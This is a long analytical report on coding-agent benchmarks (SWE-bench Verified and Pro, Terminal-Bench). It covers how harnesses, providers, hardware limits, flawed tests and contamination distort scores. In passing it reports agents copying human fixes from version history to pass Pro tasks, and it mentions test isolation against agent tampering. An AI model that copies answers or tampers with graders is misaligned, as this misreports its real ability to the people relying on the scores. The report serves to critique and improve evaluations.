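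The agent never sees that fix or the tests that will grade its patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after the fault is fixed. For the Django task, such a test could call the login function without a username and count the database queries. The other set passes both before and after the human fix, and catches patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

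This grading method is inexpensive and automatic, but programmers usually wrote each test to check one particular fix, and SWE-bench uses it to judge any fix an agent produces.

### What SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro changed

Many of the original 2,294 tasks were unfair, because their tests rejected correct repairs or their issues were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers judging each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By the difficulty estimates that Vals AI uses, a human engineer would need less than an hour for each of 455 of the 500.

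Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in 2025 as a harder replacement. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases in several programming languages, and the average solution changes 107 lines across four files. Scale's reviewers rewrite each problem and add a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call.

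Pro has three sets of tasks. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale expects AI developers to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale holds 858 more in reserve. When people quote a Pro score without further detail, they usually mean the public set.

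When Scale AI launched SWE-Bench Pro, the best model, GPT-5, solved only 23.3% of the public tasks. The same model has since scored 36.3% in runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, according to *SWE-Bench Pro*, and 41.8% in Scale's current ranking.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 45.9% on Pro in Scale's common harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. This is the best-known pair of conflicting scores, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* to argue that the harness often matters more than the model. They point out that six leading models in Scale's harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, about half the difference between the two Opus scores.

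The 45.9% comes from Scale's ranking, where it stood by January 2026. Scale used SWE-agent, a research harness, and gives a margin of 3.6 points either way. The 55.4% is much harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues credit a ranking by Morph, a company that sells search tools for coding agents. A chart by Quesma (2026), dated April 6, also shows the figure, labeled self-reported, but gives no turn limit or budget. Anthropic itself reported a different score, 51.6%. Without its settings, the 55.4% is weak evidence about harnesses.

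A better-documented comparison gives a smaller difference. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that the software company Augment Code ran Opus 4.5 in three commercial products on the same 731 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 49.75% of them in Claude Code, 3.9 points more than Scale's figure. On that evidence, switching to Claude Code makes less difference than the 4.9-point spread between models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a further run in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line.

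| Who ran Opus 4.5 | Harness and known limits | Score on Pro's public set |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | SWE-agent, 250 turns, no cost limit | 45.9% |
| Augment Code | Claude Code | 49.8% |
| Augment Code | Cursor | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2, 100 minutes per task | 51.4% |
| Anthropic | Developer's own setup | 51.6% |
| Augment Code | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Unknown | Claude Code, limits unknown | 55.4% |

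Joobandi attributes the differences to how well each product finds the relevant code. One task needed a fix to password handling in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. A keyword search finds the high-level functions, and most of the agents stopped there, but the fault was in a low-level function that a test called directly. Auggie found it through an index that groups code by meaning. Augment sells Auggie, so it has an interest in this explanation. The CAIS result also counts against the explanation, because a bare command line did as well as the products with specialised search.

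A model's score can vary even between runs that name the same harness. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a collection of published results, lists a February 2026 run of Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent at 51.6%, nearly six points above Scale's SWE-agent run. Different versions, prompts or limits could explain the difference.

Some agents also copied the human fix. The standard Pro environment included each project's full version history, where an agent with a command line could find it. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 copied the fix on 21 of 100 tasks. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its version of the benchmark. Joobandi doesn't mention any such precaution, so part of the commercial products' advantage could come from copying.

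### Epoch AI's study of harnesses

Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and moved the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch's chart, in which the two models' scores range from about 55% to 72% across three harnesses. Vals AI, which uses a single harness, scores GPT-5 at 69.0% and Kimi K2 Thinking at 60.2%. That 8.8-point lead is smaller than the largest change Epoch found for either model, so an evaluator could make either one look better by choosing which harnesses to use.

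Epoch's researchers say that weaker models depend most on the harness. They recommend using one standard harness to compare models, and a leading commercial product to find out how much a model can do. Tuning a separate harness for each model risks fitting the harness to the benchmark.

A standard harness can still favour some models. CAIS found that switching from Terminus-2 to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, raised GPT-5.4's score on Pro from 50.5% to 54.7%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. But Opus 4.5's score in Terminus-2 was within 0.2 points of Anthropic's own figure. Comparing OpenAI's models with Claude in Terminus-2 alone would therefore overstate Claude's lead.

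The developer's own product doesn't always raise the score, however. Vals AI ran Opus 4.8 on Verified in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only a command line. The model scored 85.8% in Claude Code and 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 likewise scored 76.4% in Codex and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Both commercial products cost less than half as much per task as mini-SWE-agent, so their default settings may have traded accuracy for speed and lower cost.

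Scores also depend on how the harness sends requests to the model. OpenAI reports that using its newer programming interface raises scores on Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard format that most evaluators use.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly after Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for the benchmark in February 2026. A reader who compared an old Epoch score with a new one could mistake the upgrade's effect for progress in the models.

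### How accurately providers run Kimi's tool calls

Besides cut-off replies and errors, Epoch's tests of providers found that one provider did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Providers also handled GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out, which is when these faults are most common.

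Moonshot began checking providers of its Kimi models after users complained about tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in its inputs. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the harness can't carry out the call. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent a set of 4,000 requests to each provider and measured how many of the resulting tool calls had the correct form. These are some of the results from November 2025:

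| Provider or software | Valid calls, Kimi K2 Thinking | Valid calls, Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 96.7% |
| vLLM (free software for running models) | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |

If each call has an 85% chance of being valid, only about 4% of 20-call runs would contain no faulty call. Most harnesses let the model try again, but each retry uses turns and tokens.

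Moonshot also measures whether a provider's copy of the model calls tools at the right moments, taking its own service as the reference. Precision (P) is the share of the provider's calls that the reference also made. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's calls that the provider also made. The final measure combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Moonshot's own service averages an F1 of only 84% when compared with itself on Kimi K2 0905, because the model's output is partly random, and the company accepts anything above 80%. Every tool call from the provider Groq was valid, but its F1 was 69.5%. Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many calls as Moonshot, so an agent running on its service would often have replied with text when it should have called a tool.

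Moonshot competes with these companies to sell access to Kimi, so it benefits when they look unreliable. But it has published the testing program and half of the requests, and outsiders have used them to find real faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2 made 218 valid calls when run with vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, turned empty messages into stray text, and discarded calls whose labels had a slightly unusual format. Fixing the first two faults raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without any change to the model's weights.

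### Why these faults mostly affect open-weight models

The developer of a closed model decides how it runs, so most evaluators and customers use much the same system. Anyone can run an open-weight model, and providers use different software and hardware to compete on price and speed. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark results that users raised with the company. For example, a provider may use the wrong level of randomness or fail to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

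Providers also have a strong reason to compress models, because a smaller version needs fewer expensive chips. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which occupy about two terabytes of memory at 16 bits each, one terabyte at 8 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. But compression rounds the weights, which slightly changes the probability of each word. Moonshot warns that short benchmarks can hide the damage, and it uses long mathematical answers to detect it. Agentic runs are also long, so the damage may appear there too. Developers of closed models may also compress them, but their customers all receive the version the developer chose and tested.

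This problem can especially distort private benchmarks. Epoch notes that evaluators may avoid using an open-weight model through its developer's service for private tests, because outside providers often promise better data security. They then risk testing a faulty copy of that model, while still getting the closed model from its developer. CAISI avoided this risk on PortBench by running the weights itself.

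### The latest gap on each benchmark

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on who produced the scores. The developer-reported figures below come from Morph's page, which takes them from LLM Stats, a tracking site.

| Benchmark and type of score | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, common harness (Vals AI, September 2026) | Claude Opus 5, 97.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version, 96.4% | 0.6 |
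| Verified, developer-reported (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5, 95.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro Max, 80.6% | 14.4 |
| Pro, common harness (Scale, October 2026) | Muse Spark 1.1, 61.5% | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 38.7% | 22.8 |
| Pro, developer-reported (November 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5, 89.9% | Beam 1.0, 66.1% | 23.8 |

Only the Vals AI comparison includes recent open-weight and closed models in one harness. DeepSeek trails Opus 5 there by three tasks out of 500 and costs 10 cents per task instead of $1.29. The gap on Verified is much wider in developer-reported scores, mainly because they leave out newer open-weight models. Z.ai and Moonshot have not published Verified scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which scored 95.4% and 93.4% in Vals AI's runs.

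Scale's ranking on Pro is a poor guide to the current gap because it contains no open-weight model from 2026. It may also understate how well older open-weight models perform. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15.6% in Scale's ranking but 46% in Wizwand's collection. GLM-4.6 scored 9.7% in Scale's ranking, although its predecessor, GLM-4.5, scored 35.5% in Scale's early runs. Scale limited some models to 50 turns and others to 250, which would explain these differences. In the February runs that Wizwand collected, Opus 4.5 scored 51.6% and 50.2% in two harnesses, and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% and 42.8%. The average gap between them was about six points, far smaller than the gap in Scale's ranking.

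The developer-reported gap on Pro is between Anthropic and everyone else. OpenAI's best entry is GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, slightly below the open-weight Beam 1.0, from the US company Reflection AI. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Kimi K3 has a reported score. The Opus 5.5 score may not be comparable with the others because Scale released a revised set of 642 public tasks on September 22, the day Anthropic released the model, and scores on the old and new sets can't be compared.

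### GLM-5.1's lead in April 2026

An open-weight model briefly had the highest score on Pro among the main publicly available models. In April 2026 Z.ai reported 58.4% for GLM-5.1. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and Quesma's chart from that month shows Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4 was about five of the 731 tasks, and each company used its own setup.

Scale never added GLM-5.1 to its common-harness ranking, so we can't use that ranking to check the model's lead on Pro directly. Vals AI ran GLM-5.1 on Verified, where it scored 76.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both scored 78.2%. The nine-task difference is smaller than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same agent. This independent result suggests that GLM-5.1 was close to the two closed models on short repairs, but not that it was ahead of them.

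### Flawed tests

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task is to improve diagrams of Python code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the issue. For example, the issue for one mathematical task describes a single fault, but the tests cover three.

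This makes the top scores look suspicious. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's run, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered nearly impossible to pass fairly. DeepSeek V4 Pro must have passed at least 64. Some of those tasks may be easier than the reviewers thought, since o3 occasionally solved some of the audited tasks. Otherwise, the models somehow had information about what the hidden tests required, or guessed it.

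OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. In one, the instructions call for a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two. Other tests let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI had a commercial reason to turn away from both benchmarks because Anthropic's models had higher reported scores, but it published examples, so anyone can check the flaws regardless of its motive.

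Bad grading can also shrink the gap between models. Morph cites an audit by Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, which reported that Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct repairs and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. If an agent really solves a share t of the tasks, its expected score would be:

score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t

A true gap of 20 points would then appear as 13.5 points. But these error rates can't apply equally to every model, because they would limit a perfect agent to 76%, and Anthropic reports 89.9% for Opus 5.5.

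A project may still reject a patch that passes good tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in Verified reviewed patches from five closed models. They would have rejected many that passed the tests, so a Verified score overstates how much finished work an agent can deliver.

### Contamination

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three closed models about each task in Verified, for up to 15 turns, to find out how much of the benchmark they had memorised. All three reproduced exact details of some tasks or their solutions. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the two-line fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from little more than its ID number.

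Such memories can help a model solve flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning contained the detail that Django had added this option in about version 4.1, and its repair included the option.

OpenAI tested no open-weight models in this way, so its findings don't show whether open-weight models are more contaminated than closed ones. They do show that developers of closed models can benefit from public answers. On Pro, OpenAI found that contamination was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

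### Private company code

Contamination is less likely on Scale's private set, and closed models score lower there. According to Morph, Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the public tasks and 23.4% on the private ones, while GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% and 43.4%. Memorised answers could explain part of the drop, but the private tasks may also be harder. The private ranking includes no open-weight models, so we can't tell from it whether their scores would drop more than those of closed models.

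Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) includes two open-weight models. The company licensed code from real businesses and in September 2026 tested eight models on ten tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own rate, others need a quote from an outside tax service, and exempt customers must pay no tax. The agent has to work out how the existing code handles each case and connect the service to the right account.

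| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% |

GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than a point apart on Verified, but here GLM-5.3 leads by more than 12 points. Fable 5.1, the best closed model, is ten points ahead of GLM-5.3, although GLM ran in a harness that Anthropic built for Claude. Ten tasks are far too few to measure either difference well. Fable succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts and GLM in 23, so a single task that Fable always solved and GLM never did would produce the whole gap.

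## Terminal-Bench: machine limits, benchmark versions and developers' launch tables

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a whole computer to work with, not just a codebase to repair as in SWE-bench. The memory, processor power and time that the evaluator allows are therefore part of the test. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first release in May 2025, and five more versions have followed. The same model can score above 80% on one version and below 35% on the next, so a Terminal-Bench score is hard to interpret without its version number.

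### A task from instruction to test script

According to Epoch AI, a task is a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. A container is a sealed-off space on a server, with its own files and programs, that behaves much like a separate computer. The agent works inside the container by typing commands and has to finish within a time limit.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives the example of a task in which an agent must train a fastText model, a small text classifier, on Yelp reviews. The finished model has to be smaller than 150 megabytes, label at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews correctly, and be saved as `/app/model.bin`. The instruction doesn't explain how. An agent might inspect the data, install fastText, and train a first version that is accurate enough but far too large. It then has to shrink the model without losing too much accuracy, and each round of training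 takes time and memory. The agent must pass every test to get any credit, so a 151-megabyte model that labels 70% of the reviews correctly scores zero.

According to Terminal-Bench's release announcement, the tests in version 3.0 and later run in a second container that receives only the agent's finished files. This makes it harder for agents to tamper with the tests and lets evaluators regrade old work after correcting a test.

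### From version 1.0 to version 4.1

The dates and task counts below come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, except for version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes.

| Version | Release | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully chosen tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
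| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | A new and much harder set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, about 20 repaired, more time |
| 4.1 | Late 2026 | 66 | Same tasks with corrected tests |

Version 2.1 fixed three kinds of fault (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine tasks depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark came out. Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for a different database system's dialect. Z.ai had already made its own corrected version of the benchmark, which contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs.

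These repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, the gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The order of the models hardly changed. *Benchmarks as Software*, the audit behind version 2.1, found that 19 agents' rankings before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ranking models within either version is therefore fairly safe, but comparing one model's 2.1 score with another's 2.0 score may give the first model a large advantage. No standard correction exists, because the gain varies. In Vals AI's runs, which used the same harness for both versions, GPT-5.5 gained 3.2 points and Opus 4.8 gained 1.9.

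Version 3.0 replaced the tasks with new ones that include chip designs, formal proofs, engineering drawings and music scores. Scores fell sharply, and the gaps between models also changed. The scores below are percentages for Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
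| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 5 points on version 2.1, 13 on version 3.0 and 21 on version 4.0. On the odds scale that CAISI uses, those leads are roughly 60, 110 and 170 points, so saturation of the older version explains only part of the widening. Fable also seems to be better at the kinds of task in the newer versions, or to make better use of the extra time.

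Version 4.0 gives the agent eight hours for every task, and Terminal-Bench reports that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. The maintainers removed eight tasks: two that every current model solved every time, two that models refused, two whose solutions had become public, and two with quality or compatibility problems. Although 4.0 was a maintenance release, GPT-5.6 Sol went from leading Fable 5 by less than a point on version 3.0 to trailing it by seven points on version 4.0.

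The maintainers now number versions by what evaluators must do with old results. If the first number changes, evaluators must rerun the models. If only the second changes, they can regrade the saved files, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. Version 2.1 predates this rule. It changed instructions and resources, so under the rule it would have had a new first number.

### When extra memory makes a task easier

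Anthropic's engineers noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official ranking. The company's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the difference to the servers, where container errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability caused up to 6% of tasks to fail.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a container and the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official ranking used a different hosting company, which let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

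The engineers then ran one Claude model in one harness under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount (1×) to no limit. Crashes fell at every step, from 5.8% of runs at 1× to 2.1% at 3× and 0.5% with no limit. Between 1× and 3×, the success rate varied by just under two points, which is within the range of chance. It changed so little because most of the runs that had crashed were not heading for a correct solution anyway.

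Above about 3×, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would leave more than two points of the gain unexplained. The extra memory also let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests. Removing the ceiling raised the score by 6 points in total.

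A tight memory limit can favour one model over another. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis, and under such a limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Many human programmers would take the first approach, which works well on a larger machine.

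Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. It also varied the memory available for 227 SWE-bench problems, running each problem ten times. Providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points, probably because repairing code needs fewer resources.

Six points is large compared with the usual gap between neighbouring entries in a ranking. Harbor, the platform that hosts the official results, listed 22 entries for version 2.1 in September 2026. Of the 21 gaps between neighbouring entries, 13 were smaller than one point and only two were larger than three. The top seven entries were within 4.2 points of each other. Anthropic recommends doubting any lead below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. By that standard, 19 of the 21 gaps are doubtful when the scores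 come from different setups.

Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving OpenAI's models from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered their scores on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, but that giving the agents more time for each task closed the gap, because they had been running out. Short limits especially hurt open-weight models, which often run slowly at outside providers. In Vals AI's runs on version 2.1, GLM-5.3 took an average of 13 minutes per task and DeepSeek V4 took 18, while GPT-6 Astra took less than five. The eight-hour limit in version 4.0 should remove most of this disadvantage.

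Some large differences have causes other than time limits. Vals AI scored GPT-5.5 at 76.4% in Terminus 2 and only 57.3% in Codex, the opposite of the audit's result. Its Codex runs lasted about three and a half minutes, half as long as those in Terminus 2, so most of them probably stopped early. On the official ranking, as Snorkel AI lists it, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.2%, which is 26 points higher with the same model, harness and benchmark version. A lower reasoning-effort setting in Vals AI's Codex runs could explain both their short length and their low score.

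### The September 2026 launch tables

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first days of September 2026, each with a table comparing the new model with its rivals. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that these tables made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie doubted that ranking, with good reason given the Terminal-Bench results. The table in this section shows each developer's launch figure for DeepSWE, the software benchmark that Amazon also used, beside two Terminal-Bench scores from other sources.

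| Model | DeepSWE, launch figure | Terminal-Bench 4.0, official ranking | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 14.5% (Muse Code) | 72.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.2% (Codex) | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 19.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 81.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 57.9% (Claude Code) | 85.0% |

Muse Spark is first on DeepSWE and last on both versions of Terminal-Bench. It ran in Meta's own harness, so an unfamiliar harness can't explain its 14.5% score. Vals AI also tested it at a higher effort setting, where it scored 79.0% and was still last of the four. Muse Spark may be better at the tasks in DeepSWE, but the launch figures are poor evidence of that because they don't come from a single controlled test.

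The developers were most open about where they got their rivals' scores. Google stated that these were the other developers' own figures unless noted otherwise. It took DeepSWE scores from the public ranking run by Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from the official ranking. Meta ran Muse Spark itself and took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve. Marie matched numbers to infer the likely sources for OpenAI's table. Its Terminal-Bench row matches four of Anthropic's comparison scores and Google's figure for Gemini, and its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE matches the figure in Anthropic's technical documentation.

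A developer can search for the best settings for its new model and then compare the result with old or low-effort scores for other developers' models. Marie objects to this but not to copying scores in general, and a rival's published score may be fairer than a rerun in a badly tuned harness. Marie found that developers' launch tables usually give very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling. The official Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranking is much more detailed. It lists the harness, effort setting, margin of error, token use and total cost for nearly every entry.

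The same model's score can differ by more than 20 points between tables. On AutomationBench, the test of business software, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 68.3% in Meta's and 44.3% in a ranking on Snorkel AI's site that gives no partial credit. Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol in both AutomationBench comparisons, so the order of models may stay the same even when their scores differ.

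Amazon's launch table for Ergo is more informative. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost about ten times as much. The cost figure needs more checking than the scores because lower cost is the main argument for buying Ergo.

If the tenfold difference applies to each attempt, Ergo costs about an eighth as much as Opus per completed task. A business could also try Ergo first and give the failed tasks to Opus. For every 100 tasks, it would pay for 100 Ergo attempts and 35 Opus attempts, or 45% of the cost of using Opus for everything. The real saving would be smaller, because the tasks that Ergo fails are probably harder and more expensive than average, and somebody has to check which ones failed. That check costs almost nothing for tasks with good automatic tests.

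### GLM-5.3 and the effect of post-training

GLM-5.3 reportedly scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 4.6% for GLM-5.2. These figures are almost certainly for version 3.0, on which GLM-5.2 scored 5.1% in the official results. They can't be for version 2.1, because GLM-5.2 scored 67.8% on it in Vals AI's runs. GLM-5.3 scored 41.8% in the official ranking for version 4.0, and comparing that score with GLM-5.2's 4.6% would overstate the improvement by more than half.

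On 74 tasks, the rise is equivalent to going from about three solved to 21. Both releases use the same base model, according to Z.ai's announcement of *GLM-5.3*, so the rise comes from post-training alone. Post-training can include practice on long tasks with tools, where the developer rewards successful attempts. Z.ai also reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, up from 29 for GLM-5.2.

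Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a second but less clear example, because Moonshot trained it from Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and also replaced part of the model's internal structure. In Agent Arena, which rates models on real users' sessions, Kimi's rating for running shell commands reliably rose from 4.5% below the average model to 7.9% above it (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

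These cases suggest that a developer can add a lot of agentic skill without training a new base model, which is the most expensive part of the work. That would help open-weight developers with fewer chips catch up. However, the GLM result doesn't show that post-training can do this for any base model. GLM-5.2 may already have had most of the necessary knowledge and needed only further training to plan, check its work and persist. Z.ai may also have trained the model on tasks that closely resemble Terminal-Bench's, in which case some of the gain would not extend to other kinds of tasks.

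Vals AI's results partly support that concern. On version 2.1, in the Terminus 2 harness, GLM-5.3 scored 71.5%, less than four points above GLM-5.2. Saturation can't explain such a small gain, because the best models score above 87% on that version. On the odds scale, GLM-5.3 improved by about 370 points on version 3.0 but only about 30 on version 2.1. Short time limits may have held it back on the older version, and the harnesses may also have differed. Running both models on version 4.0, in the same harness and at the same effort setting, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

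### The current gap in one harness

Artificial Analysis runs every model on version 4.0 in mini-SWE-agent, with three attempts per task and up to 500 steps in each. It uses the benchmark's own time and resource limits, and the harness never summarises the history, so the agent always sees everything it has done. An open-weight model is currently in first place:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
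| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 67.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 65.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 64.1% |

Kimi's two-point lead amounts to about four successful attempts out of 198. Entries with similar scores on the official ranking have margins of error of about three points, so this is a tie. Even a tie is a big change from the end of September, when GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 23 points on the official ranking, with both models in Claude Code. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 and released the weights on November 5. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, slightly below the independent score, so this launch claim holds up.

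Users can download the model from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, but it is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits. Most users will therefore depend on a provider, as they do with closed models.

Terminal-Bench's tasks are public, and its agents have internet access, although their instructions forbid them to look for solutions. On Amazon's private coding tasks, the same Kimi model was 27 points behind Opus 5.5. Open-weight models also compare less well with closed ones on Agent Arena than on Terminal-Bench. Agent Arena's ratings draw on signals such as whether users confirmed that a task was complete, complained or had to correct the agent. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-rated open-weight model but ranked 13th overall.

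## Experiments that run the same models in different harnesses

Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with the best closed models on Terminal-Bench, but it ran all of them in one harness, mini-SWE-agent. Several research groups have run many models in many harnesses on the same tasks, which shows how much such a finding depends on the harness. Changing the harness often moves all the models' scores in the same direction and leaves the gaps between them roughly unchanged, but it can also help one model and hurt another. In some of these experiments, changing the harness put an open-weight model ahead of a closed model that had been leading.

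### Splitting a score into its parts

In *MedicalHarness*, their study of medical tasks, Wang and colleagues write each score as a sum:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The overall average covers every model, harness and run. The model effect is a model's average across all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is a harness's average across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is a model-harness pair's average score minus the overall average and both effects, so it is positive if a harness suits a model unusually well. Run-to-run variation is the difference between a single run's score and the pair's average.

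When two models run in the same harness, the average and the harness effect are the same for both and cancel out:

lead of A over B = (model effect of A − model effect of B) + (interaction of A − interaction of B) + chance

A harness that raises every model's score by 20 points therefore doesn't change any lead. Apart from chance, only the interaction between model and harness can change a lead. In these invented numbers, model A leads model B by 10 points in harness 1, and the other columns show four possible results in harness 2.

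| | Harness 1 | Harness 2: no interaction | Harness 2: lead widens | Harness 2: lead closes | Harness 2: lead reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 80 | 85 | 75 | 70 |
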